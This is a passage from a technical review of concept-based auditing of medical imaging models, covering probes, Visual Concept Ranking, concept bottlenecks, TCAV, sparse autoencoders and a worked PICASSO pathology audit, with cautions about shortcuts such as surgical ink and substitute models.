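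Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a general-purpose language model that answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 23 features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for 23 that ranked high only on the probe list and 1.0% for random features. Probe alignment was therefore better than chance at identifying features that affected the answer, but it was a poor substitute for testing them by intervention.

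A model may also use a concept that a probe fails to detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### When observation is enough

Some tasks don't require knowing which concepts a model uses. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues found that orange stickers, which some clinics use to mark lesions, appeared mostly beside benign lesions in a large public collection. A developer can fix that imbalance in the data before training a model. An auditor can often find out what a feature represents from well-chosen images. The results of Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital that needs warnings about individual errors should start with the model's confidence.

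In other cases, the auditor has only enough access to observe the model. MA-MONET needs just images and outputs, so it works on a commercial model that an auditor can reach only through the vendor's interface. The auditor should then describe the result as an association. If the auditor can't submit edited images and has only a log of past predictions, they probably won't be able to determine whether the model relies on the concept.

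### Visual Concept Ranking

Janizek and colleagues published Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) in February 2026. Like a correlational audit, VCR can search a very large vocabulary, but it uses the model's gradients to estimate how the output would respond to each concept. It works on multimodal models whose internals the auditor can access. The auditor supplies a prompt, a few hundred images without concept labels, and a list of words. For dermatology, the list contained about 20,000 common English words and additional specialist terms.

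1. A separate vision-language model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each word $k$ matches each image $i$. The score $Y_{i,k}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the word.

2. The auditor runs the audited model on every image and records its activations $a_i$ at one layer, at the end of the prompt. Ridge regression then finds a vector that predicts the word's scores from the activations:

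$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_w \; \lVert Aw - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $A$ contains the activations of all the images, and $y_k$ contains their scores for word $k$. With thousands of activations and only hundreds of images, many vectors would fit equally well, and the penalty $\lambda$ selects one. Scaling that vector to length 1 gives the concept vector $v_k$.

3. The auditor computes $S(a_i)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to "malignant" (averaged over word pieces if the model splits the word). The concept's score is the mean rate at which $S$ changes along the vector:

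$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k$$

4. The auditor repeats the process on bootstrap samples of the images and tests whether the mean score differs from zero. With 20,000 words and the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 irrelevant words would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of words, giving 0.0000025.

The calculation took 60 to 90 seconds for one layer on a single graphics card, and going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds. The significance test is weaker than its threshold suggests because it treats the bootstrap repeats as independent evidence. They all come from the same few hundred images, so running more repeats lowers the p-value without adding any patients. A significant result mainly means that the score keeps the same sign when the images are resampled.

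The vector in step 2 is a linear probe, and step 3 is what takes VCR beyond probing. But VCR never moves the activations along the vector, although concept vectors can serve as handles for doing so. The gradient predicts the effect of a small step of size $\varepsilon$:

$$S(a + \varepsilon v_k) \approx S(a) + \varepsilon\, \nabla S(a) \cdot v_k$$

Predictions based on the gradient can be badly wrong for a large change in activation. Suppose a model's logit for "malignant" is 7 times the ink activation, and the activation is 1. The probability is 99.9%, and the gradient of its logarithm is only 0.006, so ink looks almost irrelevant. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the probability to 50% and its logarithm by 0.69, about a hundred times the change predicted from the gradient.

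### How well the ranking matched true effects

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on simple pictures with measurable true effects. They made eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, and fine-tuned a model on 400 pictures in which a feature was correlated with the label to a chosen degree. They measured each feature's true effect on a balanced set of 200 pictures, as the difference in the mean probability of "positive" with and without the feature. Sixteen features, five levels of correlation and ten repeats gave 800 conditions.

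VCR scores correlated with the true effects at $r$ = 0.53, accounting for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed on the two pairs about position (left or right, and top or bottom), where saliency maps do best.

In these tests a purely correlational method did slightly better than VCR, because the training and audit pictures had similar correlations. VCR did better only when the team reversed the correlation of one feature, which was present in 10% of positive and 90% of negative pictures in training, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative pictures in the audit. VCR then got the direction of that feature's effect right 92% of the time, against 18% for the correlational method. Both methods were right at least 98% of the time about the feature whose correlation hadn't changed. VCR's extra access requirements are therefore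 most justified when the auditor doesn't know what the model trained on, as is usual with someone else's model.

### Ink, faces and scalps

The dermatology audit began with the odd result that giving OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model, a few labelled examples in its prompt made it better at classifying lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. The team ran VCR separately for each skin type, with and without the examples.

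"Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) was among the top concepts raising the probability of malignancy in every setting except light skin with examples. Neither name was right, because the images that best matched the two concepts showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Doctors mark lesions they already find suspicious, so the ink is a shortcut for predicting malignancy.

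The team tested VCR's prediction by drawing four purple dots on generated images of plain skin without lesions and measuring the change in the log-probability of "malignant". The dots affected the output on dark skin with and without the examples, but on light skin only without them, as VCR had predicted. This is good evidence that the model responds to ink and that the response depends on both skin type and prompt. It doesn't establish that ink caused the change in accuracy, and the size of the effect may differ for real pen marks around real lesions.

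In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, the concepts that lowered the probability of malignancy included "collar", "neck" and "teeth", which matched images showing a patient's face. Another was "hair", whose best-matching images showed scalps. The team compared generated pictures of plain skin with pictures of faces and of scalps, and the model gave "malignant" a significantly lower probability for the faces and scalps. They warn that such a bias could lead to missed diagnoses. However, the pictures contained no lesions and showed only light skin, so it is unknown how often the model would miss a real cancer on the scalp.

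The team also had the larger model classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and "wiring" ranked among the top concepts. The best-matching X-rays showed pacemaker leads, ECG leads and other devices, which indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The team didn't edit any X-rays to test this, so the model's reliance on wires remains a well-supported guess.

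## Obtaining concepts that can be adjusted

To intervene on a suspected concept, an auditor needs a number that tracks the concept and a rule for changing the model's internal state to match a new value of that number. A developer can build named concepts into the model from the start. If the model is already trained, an auditor can learn a concept's direction from labelled examples, edit the embedding until a probe's output matches the desired concepts, or train a sparse autoencoder.

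### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input $x$ and computes its output from those predictions alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c)$$

To intervene, the auditor replaces one entry of $\hat c$ and runs $h$ again. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this old idea for modern neural networks. Their medical dataset consisted of 36,369 knee X-rays on which radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, as well as the overall severity of osteoarthritis.

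The team trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent scheme, $h$ learns from the radiologists' own concept grades. In the sequential scheme, $h$ learns from the predictions of a finished $g$. The joint scheme trains both at once by minimising

$$L_Y\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the severity grade, $L_C$ is the error in one concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. The sequential and joint models predicted severity with a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Bottlenecks did cost some accuracy on bird photographs, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%.

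The method needs concept labels for the training cases, which few clinical datasets have. An edit is only as meaningful as the concept prediction it replaces, and a concept score can carry other information about the case (leakage). The model's output must also depend on the input only through the concepts. If a model reports "pleural effusion" as a side output but computes its diagnosis separately, changing the reported effusion does not change the diagnosis.

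### Bottlenecks fitted beside an existing model

Most audits concern a model already trained without a bottleneck. A post hoc concept bottleneck model adds one afterwards. The developer keeps the foundation model, trains a layer that turns its embeddings into concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. This classifier replaces the original downstream model, so an intervention on it shows how the replacement behaves, which may differ from how the hospital's model behaves.

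A substitute can be as accurate as the audited model and still disagree with it about many patients. If each detects 40 of 50 pneumonias but they miss different patients, they disagree about 20 of the 50. The auditor should therefore run both models on the same held-out patients and compare their logits for each patient. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the logits of substitutes built by a language model differed from those of the audited models by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's substitutes. A difference of 0.126 turns a probability of 50% into 53%.

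Two models can have a small average difference and still disagree seriously about some patients. If 2% of patients have ink on the skin and the models' logits differ by 3 for those patients, this adds only 0.06 to the average difference. The auditor should also report the largest differences and repeat the comparison among patients with the suspected concept.

A substitute model may use different concepts from the original even if their outputs agree closely on every group. Suppose the original computes its logit as −2 + 3 × opacity and the substitute computes −2 + 3 × effusion. If opacity and effusion are both present or both absent on 95% of films, the two logits are identical on those films and the mean absolute difference across all films is only 0.15. But removing the effusion from a film lowers the substitute's logit by 3 and leaves the original's unchanged. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026)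 reports a similar problem in language models, where matching predictions did not guarantee that a substitute gave the same importance to each part of the input. It recommends testing a substitute at the level of analysis it will be used for. For a concept audit, that means making the same change to both models' inputs, such as erasing the laterality marker from a film, and checking that both outputs change in the same way. The substitute is unnecessary if the auditor can pass edited embeddings to the original model.

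A substitute for a model may miss the part worth auditing. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how well linear substitutes reproduced neural networks that predict a numerical value. Some substitutes matched their network closely but lacked the accuracy that set it apart from simpler models. In several cases, the substitute did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Agreement between predictions also says nothing about whether the concepts deserve their names. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept layer with random numbers and still obtained competitive accuracy. They explain this with a simple construction. Suppose the embeddings vary in only $m$ directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, and a random matrix $P$ turns each embedding $z$ into at least $m$ meaningless scores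 $s = Pz$. A classifier can then recover the embedding exactly,

$$z = U(PU)^{+}s$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, and apply the original model to it. Such a substitute would agree with the audited model on every patient, though none of its "concepts" means anything. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) limits this freedom by using a linear substitute with no trainable parameters of its own, and it compares all of the model's outputs.

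Schmalwasser and colleagues trace wrong concepts to two problems with the labels, which can equally distort the concept vectors and probes described below. First, developers may learn the concepts from a different collection of images, where the same finding looks different. A quick check is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it can do this, the more error the auditor should expect in the concepts. Second, software may supply the labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the concept layer learns consistent ones, such as marking pneumothorax on every film with a chest drain.

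### Concept vectors from labelled examples

A concept vector lets the auditor adjust a concept without replacing the downstream model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the best-known version. The auditor collects examples of a concept and a set of random images, runs both through the model, and trains a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples. As few as 30 example images can be enough.

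Like Visual Concept Ranking, TCAV uses the rate at which the output $f$ changes along the vector and doesn't move the embedding. Its score is the share of cases in a class for which that rate is positive:

$$S(z) = \nabla f(z)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{\text{cases with } S(z) > 0\}}{\#\{\text{cases}\}}$$

The score ignores the size of the effect. A concept that adds 0.001 to every logit scores 1.0, and so does one that adds 3. An auditor who wants the size can move the embedding to a chosen level $t$ along the vector (scaled to length 1):

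$$z' = z + (t - v\cdot z)\,v$$

If films with effusion average 4 along the vector and films without it average 1, then setting $t$ to 4 gives a film without effusion the value typical of films with it.

The main weakness is that any two sets of images produce a vector. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 30 examples from 30 others perfectly, even if the split is random. The auditor should therefore test the classifier on images it has not seen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by retraining the classifier with different random images, typically 500 times, and discarding a concept unless its TCAV score differs consistently from 0.5.

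A stable vector may still represent something the examples share other than the intended concept. When the team used a vector made from pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, probably because executives often wear pinstriped suits. Similarly, a vector learned from effusions all filmed at the bedside may partly represent portable X-ray machines. The remedy is to choose comparison images that differ from the examples only in the concept, which here means bedside films without effusion.

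### Editing the embedding until a probe agrees

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, adjust several concepts in a finished network at once. They need a small set of cases with concept labels, separate from the training data, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe $q$ that predicts all the concepts from the embedding $z$.
2. Choose the desired concept values $c'$ and search for an edited embedding $z'$ that satisfies the probe while staying close to the original:

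$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z),\,c'\big) + d(z,\tilde z)$$

3. Pass $z'$ to the rest of the network and read the new output.

Here $L_C$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired values, $d$ is usually the Euclidean distance, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $L_C$ and $d$.

With one linear probe and an exact target, the search moves the embedding along the probe's vector, as in the previous method. The two methods differ when there are two or more concepts. Suppose the vectors for effusion and edema (both of length 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving 1 unit along the effusion vector also raises the edema reading by 0.6. The search can instead raise effusion by 1 and keep edema fixed by moving 1.25 units at right angles to the edema vector. It can only keep a concept fixed if the probe covers that concept.

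The team measures how useful such edits are with a quantity called intervenability, the average fall in prediction error when the edit supplies new concept values, usually the true ones:

$$E\big[\,L_Y(f(z),\,y) - L_Y(f(z'),\,y)\,\big]$$

If the model gives a diseased patient a probability of 50% and the edit raises it to 80%, the logarithmic error falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and the case contributes 0.47. If the edit lowers the probability to 20%, the case contributes −0.92.

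Intervenability measures how much a clinician could improve a model's predictions by correcting concepts, not how much the model relies on them. As Laguna and colleagues point out, if a model already represents a concept almost perfectly, its predictions improve little when the concept is set to its true value, however much the model uses it. Reliance on a shortcut can even make intervenability negative at a hospital where the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. An auditor should therefore measure reliance by the effect on the output, $\Delta_j(v)$.

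The chest X-ray results show how the method can fail. The team used 54,276 films, one per patient, from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. The networks predicted whether a film showed any finding. The concepts were 13 labels, such as edema, fracture and support devices, that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

| Model | AUC without edits | Effect of supplying true concepts |
|---|---|---|
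| Original network | 0.789 | No useful improvement |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | Less improvement than in the fine-tuned network |
| Post hoc bottleneck | 0.801 | Slightly better, unchanged or worse |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.808 | Clear improvement |

Whether a film shows any finding follows almost directly from the 13 labels, so the true labels should have helped the original network a great deal. The team suggests that the network may not depend strongly on these concepts. The edits may also have missed the concepts, since linear probes detected them with an average AUC of only 0.743. Weak probes can't be the whole explanation, because probes with an average AUC of 0.716 allowed useful edits in simulated data. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, so a similar null result in an audit would not establish that the model ignores the findings.

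Fine-tuning solved the problem by retraining the layers after the embedding to predict well when half of the concepts were set to their true values. The fine-tuned network may be a better product, but an auditor who tests it is testing a changed model and would have to compare it with the original, as with any other substitute.

In the simulated data, embeddings edited with $\lambda$ = 0.2 mostly stayed among the real embeddings, but many edited with $\lambda$ = 0.4 fell outside them. The main experiments used $\lambda$ = 0.8, so some of the edits may have put the networks into states that no real case produces.

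### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far require the auditor to name the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from embeddings alone, without labels. *Glyph* uses a typical design for its CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory data. It first rescales each entry of the embedding by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The encoder then computes a score for each of 8,192 possible features and keeps only the 40 highest, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from those:

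$$\tilde z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad c = \text{TopK}(W\tilde z + b), \qquad \hat z = \sum_j c_j\,w_j + b'$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the directions $w_j$ and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ to minimise $\lVert \tilde z - \hat z\rVert^2$. Because the sparsity constraint allows only 40 active features per case, each feature tends to represent a pattern that recurs in a limited group of patients. A feature that ranks 41st becomes zero, so an activation of zero doesn't prove that the finding is absent.

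Each $w_j$ has length 1, so raising an activation by 2 moves the rescaled embedding a distance of 2. To edit the original embedding $z$, the auditor multiplies each entry of that change by its standard deviation and adds the result to $z$.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to split broad findings into many narrow features. Glyph counters this with a Matryoshka design, which uses nested sets of features. The first 128 features must reconstruct the embedding as well as they can on their own, as must the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set of 8,192. This pushes the early features towards broad patterns and leaves the details to later ones.

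The auditor needs many embeddings, though the number varies widely. Glyph trained on 15,331 CT studies and PICASSO on more than 120 million tissue tiles. The auditor also can't choose what the dictionary will contain. Glyph found 3,315 features in the reports but only 343 in the CT images, and no single feature isolated the loss of protein in urine, a standard measure of chronic kidney disease. To study a finding that no single feature isolates, the auditor would have to collect labels and use a concept vector or a probe.

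Accurate reconstruction does not show that a sparse autoencoder's features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices, including embeddings from a network with random weights as a control. The autoencoders reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variance in the random network's embeddings, compared with 89.0% to 94.1% for the trained version of the same network. But classifiers that used the random network to recognise anatomy reached an AUC of at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the trained network's embeddings.

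### Giving a feature a name

The images that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of it. For example, a feature for pale staining may respond most strongly to empty slides (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, 2026).

They tested how the choice of example images affects automatic labels. A multimodal model described a feature from example images, and a judge used the description to predict which held-out images would activate the feature. The semantic label quality score is the F1 score of these predictions, which penalises both missed and false detections. Guessing scores about 50%. On histopathology images, labels based on the most extreme examples scored 63.6%. Using examples drawn at random from above the 40th percentile of positive activations raised the score to 69.9%.

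Glyph follows a similar procedure with text. A language model reads the data of 20 patients with high activations and 20 with activations at or near zero, then names in one sentence what distinguishes the first group. To test the name, the model receives it with the data of 40 new patients in random order and has to pick out the 20 with high activations. The name passes if the model classifies at least 75% of the patients correctly, which random picking would achieve only about once in 500 attempts.

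In the results published in November 2026, 88.6% of the report-derived concepts met this threshold, compared with 52.5% of the image concepts. The team named only concepts associated with a later disease, 397 across all three kinds of data, so these figures don't describe the whole dictionary. The language model also named the image concepts by reading the radiology reports, without seeing the scans, so a feature for something that radiologists can see but rarely write down would fail the threshold.

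At least one feature did fail for that reason. The automatic method could not name image feature I76, but radiologists who looked at the scans found severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Expert review doesn't always produce a name. Feature I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases studied. The team traced it to the region of the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins by masking parts of 15 scans, but still calls it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". An auditor can raise or lower a feature like this and measure the effect, but can't yet say which clinical finding the model is using.

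### What the tests of a name can miss

A label can pass Glyph's test and still be wrong. Suppose a feature that responds to chest drains is labelled "pneumothorax", and 80% of films with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 10% of films without a drain. If half the films in the test set show a drain, the wrong label classifies 85% of the set correctly. Only films that show one finding without the other reveal the error. Visual Concept Ranking similarly mislabelled surgical ink as "tattoo".

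A test's difficulty also depends on the alternatives it offers. Wesp and colleagues asked a judge to choose the true description of a feature from five, four of which belonged to other features. The judge ranked the true one first for 170 of 250 features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and for 141 of 250 from BiomedParse, a medical one. Random guessing would get about 50 right. But the judge saw the same images used to produce the description, and the team had selected the 250 features that looked most coherent. The labels mostly concerned the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and demographics, and the dataset excluded pathological cases, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method can name signs of disease.

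Generated images offer a more direct way to separate findings that occur together. Meissen and colleagues raised and lowered a feature in an embedding, then generated an image from each version. The two images should differ only in the target concept. The team compared labels based on these counterfactual pairs with labels based on real images that had high and low activations.

| Images | Model that wrote the labels | F1 with real images | F1 with generated pairs |
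|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic faces | Qwen3-VL | 66.9% | 64.7% |
| Histopathology | GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 60.5% |
| Satellite images | GPT-4.1 | 69.6% | 65.2% |

The pairs helped only on faces, and only with one of the two labelling models. On histopathology they did worse than showing no contrasting images, which scored 67.8%. The team's explanation is that glasses or a hat can be added to a face without changing the rest, whereas "dense cellular architecture" describes a whole tissue image and has no obvious opposite. The different image generator used for histopathology might also have lowered the score, but the satellite images support the team's explanation because they also scored worse with the same kind of generator as the faces.

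Well-chosen real images are currently better evidence than generated ones for naming a feature in pathology, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues found on bird photographs. Generated images that show the effect of raising a feature can still help an auditor check what the intervention changes. Labels are usually tested against activations, which come from the encoder, while an intervention adds the decoder's direction $w_j$ to the embedding. A feature can therefore respond to tissue folds but have a direction that also darkens the stain. If the image generator is accurate, the auditor may see this in pictures of the edited embedding.

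### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the access the auditor has, the labels available, and whether the concepts are known in advance.

| Access to the model | Concept labels available | Concepts known in advance? | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can train a new model | For the training cases | Yes | Concept bottleneck model | Concept scores may carry other information |
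| Can run edited embeddings | A few dozen examples of one concept | Yes | Concept vector | Examples may share something besides the concept |
| Can run edited embeddings | A small set labelled for several concepts | Yes | Probe and edit | A weak probe can make a used concept look unused |
| Can run edited embeddings | None | Yes | Sparse autoencoder, searched for a matching feature | The dictionary may not contain the concept |
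| Can run edited embeddings | None | No | Sparse autoencoder, with names tested afterwards | Some features will have no reliable name |
| Can export embeddings but not run edited ones | Some cases, or labels from software | Yes | Post hoc bottleneck, reported as a substitute | It may use different concepts from the audited model |
| Outputs only | Any | Yes | Edit the input instead | Only concepts that can be edited cleanly in the image or text |

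## Running an audit: a pathology example from start to finish

PICASSO is a useful example because Kim and colleagues took it through most stages of an active audit, from training a dictionary to changing a model's predictions, and published enough numbers for a reader to check several of the results.

### Training the dictionary

The team started with 11,603 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, covering 32 types of cancer. They cut the slides into about 154 million square tiles, each 128 micrometres across, and trained the dictionary on 80% of the tiles, more than 120 million. They kept all the tiles from each slide in the same part of the split, so no test tiles came from slides used in training.

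Virchow2, a pathology foundation model, turned each tile into an embedding of 1,280 numbers. The sparse autoencoder has 40,960 features, 32 times the length of the embedding, and keeps only the 30 most active for each tile. About 10,000 of the features are active in more than one tile in a thousand, and these make up the usable vocabulary. The team tried limits of 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 active features and chose 30, the smallest limit at which the features still explained more than 80% of the variance in the embeddings.

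That leaves up to a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a downstream model might depend on the missing part. The team therefore ran their downstream models on both the original and rebuilt embeddings and compared the outputs. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was below 0.01.

An average this small can still hide bad cases. The divergence is about 0.01 if every prediction moves from 50% to 57%, but also if one prediction in 300 falls from 95% to 5% and the rest don't change. An auditor should check the rebuilt output for each case in the audit and separately report any case where rebuilding alone changes the decision.

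### Drawing an edited embedding

Nobody can tell from an embedding's 1,280 numbers how an edit has changed the tissue it represents, so the team used Emb2Img, an image generator that draws a tile from an embedding. It follows the design of Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, but takes an embedding in place of the text. It starts from random noise and removes it in 100 steps, each guided by the embedding. The team trained it on the same tiles and embeddings as the dictionary. Training took almost six days on four graphics processors.

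To name a concept, two pathologists first described what the tiles that activated it most strongly had in common. The team then raised the concept's activation in steps, keeping the other activations fixed, and generated an image at each step. When they raised the activation of a "lymphocyte" concept, for example, the images filled with lymphocytes.

The pictures help the auditor name the concept, but they play no part in measuring the effect, because the downstream model receives the edited embedding, not the picture. The auditor should start every picture in a series from the same random noise, so that differences in the noise aren't mistaken for effects of the edit. Emb2Img may draw plausible tissue from an embedding that no real tile would produce, so a realistic picture doesn't prove that the edit was realistic. At least one pathologist should describe the series without knowing the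 proposed name, because knowing it may bias what they see.

### Two ways to write back an edit

After changing the concept activations, the auditor needs an embedding to give the downstream model. Write $c$ for the original list of activations, $\tilde c$ for the edited list, $W_D$ for the matrix whose columns are the concept directions $w_j$, and $b'$ for the decoder's offset. The auditor can replace the embedding with the decoded one, or add only the decoded difference to the original embedding $z$:

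$$z_{\text{replace}} = W_D\,\tilde c + b' \qquad\qquad z_{\text{add}} = z + W_D(\tilde c - c)$$

The second formula extends the single-concept edit that Gu and colleagues used to any number of concepts. Both follow from the decoder being linear, and they differ by a fixed amount, the reconstruction error $e$:

$$z_{\text{add}} = z_{\text{replace}} + e, \qquad e = z - (W_D\,c + b')$$

The baseline for replacement is the downstream model's output for the rebuilt but unedited embedding, and the baseline for addition is its output for $z$ itself. With these baselines, the two methods give exactly the same effect if the downstream model is linear.

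With a nonlinear model, addition and replacement can give different results. Suppose part of a model computes a score and passes on only the amount above 1. The score is 2 for the original embedding and 1.2 for the rebuilt one, and the edit lowers either score by 1. The amount passed on falls from 1 to 0 with addition and from 0.2 to 0 with replacement, so the same edit appears to have a fifth of the effect with replacement.

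Addition is usually better for auditing a model in use, because the unedited case gives exactly the output that the hospital sees. Replacement is convenient when the output must be a function of the concepts alone, as in the attribution method below. Kim and colleagues also used replacement to remove tissue folds. If part of the concept remains in $e$, neither formula measures its effect. For example, if a fold adds 3 to a linear model's logit through its own features and another 1 through the reconstruction error, both methods give an effect of 3. Running both takes little extra work, and a large disagreement suggests that the result depends on something not captured by the dictionary.

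### The tumour detector

The team first audited a model that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They used CAMELYON16, a public set of 400 slides from two Dutch hospitals, in which pathologists had marked whether each slide contained tumour.

For tasks with slide-level labels, the team's downstream models transform the embedding $z_i$ of every tile, average the results with learned weights $a_i$, and compute the output from the average:

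$$\hat Y = g\Big(\sum_i a_i\,h(z_i)\Big), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

An edit can therefore change what a tile contributes, how much weight the tile gets, or both. In a simplified slide, a tumour tile that scores 4 and normal tissue that scores −2 each get half of the weight, giving a logit of 1. If the edit lowers the tumour tile's score to −2, the logit falls to −2. If the edit leaves the score at 4 but reduces the tile's weight to 0.1, the logit falls to −1.4. The auditor can tell these two effects apart by running the edited slide again with the original weights.

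### Integrated Gradients over concepts

Kim and colleagues ranked the concepts with Integrated Gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method to divide a model's output among the parts of its input, such as pixels. PICASSO uses it to divide the output among concepts instead.

An ordinary gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, which is why ink could look irrelevant to a model that was already 99.9% sure. Integrated Gradients follows the gradient all the way from a baseline to the actual case. If $f(c)$ is the output for the embedding decoded from $c$, and $c^0$ is the baseline list of activations, the share of concept $j$ is

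$$\text{IG}_j(c) = (c_j - c^0_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(c^0 + \alpha(c - c^0)\big)}{\partial c_j}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the concepts move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their real ones. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 runs of the model.

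If an output equals a concept's activation from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at an activation of 2 is 0. As the activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 attributes a change of 1 to the concept, which is the whole change in the output.

PICASSO uses a baseline of zero for every concept. Inactive concepts then receive a share of exactly zero, because $c_j - c^0_j = 0$, and at most 30 concepts divide the credit for any tile. The shares also have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

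$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j(c) = f(c) - f(0)$$

The auditor can use this to check the arithmetic. If a tile's logit is 4 and the baseline logit is −2, the shares should add up to 6. If they add up to 5.2, the computer probably averaged the gradient at too few points.

The credit is relative to $f(0)$, the model's output for an embedding made of the decoder's offset alone, which doesn't correspond to any real tile. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, which for a tumour detector means a confident "normal". If the model already called tumour at the baseline, the shares would not explain why it called tumour on the tile.

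### Credit is not the same as the effect of removal

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of mathematical requirements single out Integrated Gradients, but that each fixes the path in advance. The straight line is a reasonable choice, but it can give a surprising result when a model has a backup.

The earlier tumour model with redundant findings shows the problem. Its logit is −3 + 6 × max($a$, $b$), where $a$ is enlarged nuclei and $b$ is crowded sheets of cells. Suppose a tile has $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.9. Along the straight line from zero to these values, $a$ is slightly larger than $b$, so only $a$ affects the maximum. A common alternative, Shapley values, averages each concept's effect on the logit over the two orders in which the concepts can be added.

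| Measure | Enlarged nuclei | Crowded sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Fall in logit when removed alone | 0.6 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit for the tumour call to the nuclei, but removing them lowers the logit only from 3 to 2.4. The crowded sheets get no credit, although reversing the call requires removing both the nuclei and the sheets. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example that uses a minimum instead of a maximum, and say that preferring one division of the credit over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

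The difficulty disappears when the rest of the model is linear. A concept's share is then $c_j(\beta \cdot w_j)$, exactly the amount the logit falls when the auditor removes the concept. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that Integrated Gradients is one of four methods that achieve the highest theoretical scores on three standard tests of such rankings when the concepts come from a network's penultimate layer. The linear step after that layer helps explain this result. A slide model with learned weights has more than a linear step after the embedding, so the result doesn't cover it, and the auditor has to test the ranking by removing concepts.

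### Removing the top five concepts

Kim and colleagues took 1,000 samples that the model had classified as tumour, set the concepts to zero in order of importance, and recorded the proportion of samples that changed to "normal". Plotting this proportion against the number of concepts removed gives an ablation curve. Removing the top five concepts reversed more than 80% of the classifications.

Five concepts are a sixth of the 30 active in a tile, though a tiny fraction of the 40,960 in the dictionary. They probably account for more than a sixth of the total activation, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the activation and so tends to favour strongly active concepts. The result is good evidence that the ranking finds concepts that affect the model's decisions. It is weaker evidence for the team's description of a "sparse" set of features behind those decisions, since most of the sparsity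 comes from the limit of 30 active concepts per tile.

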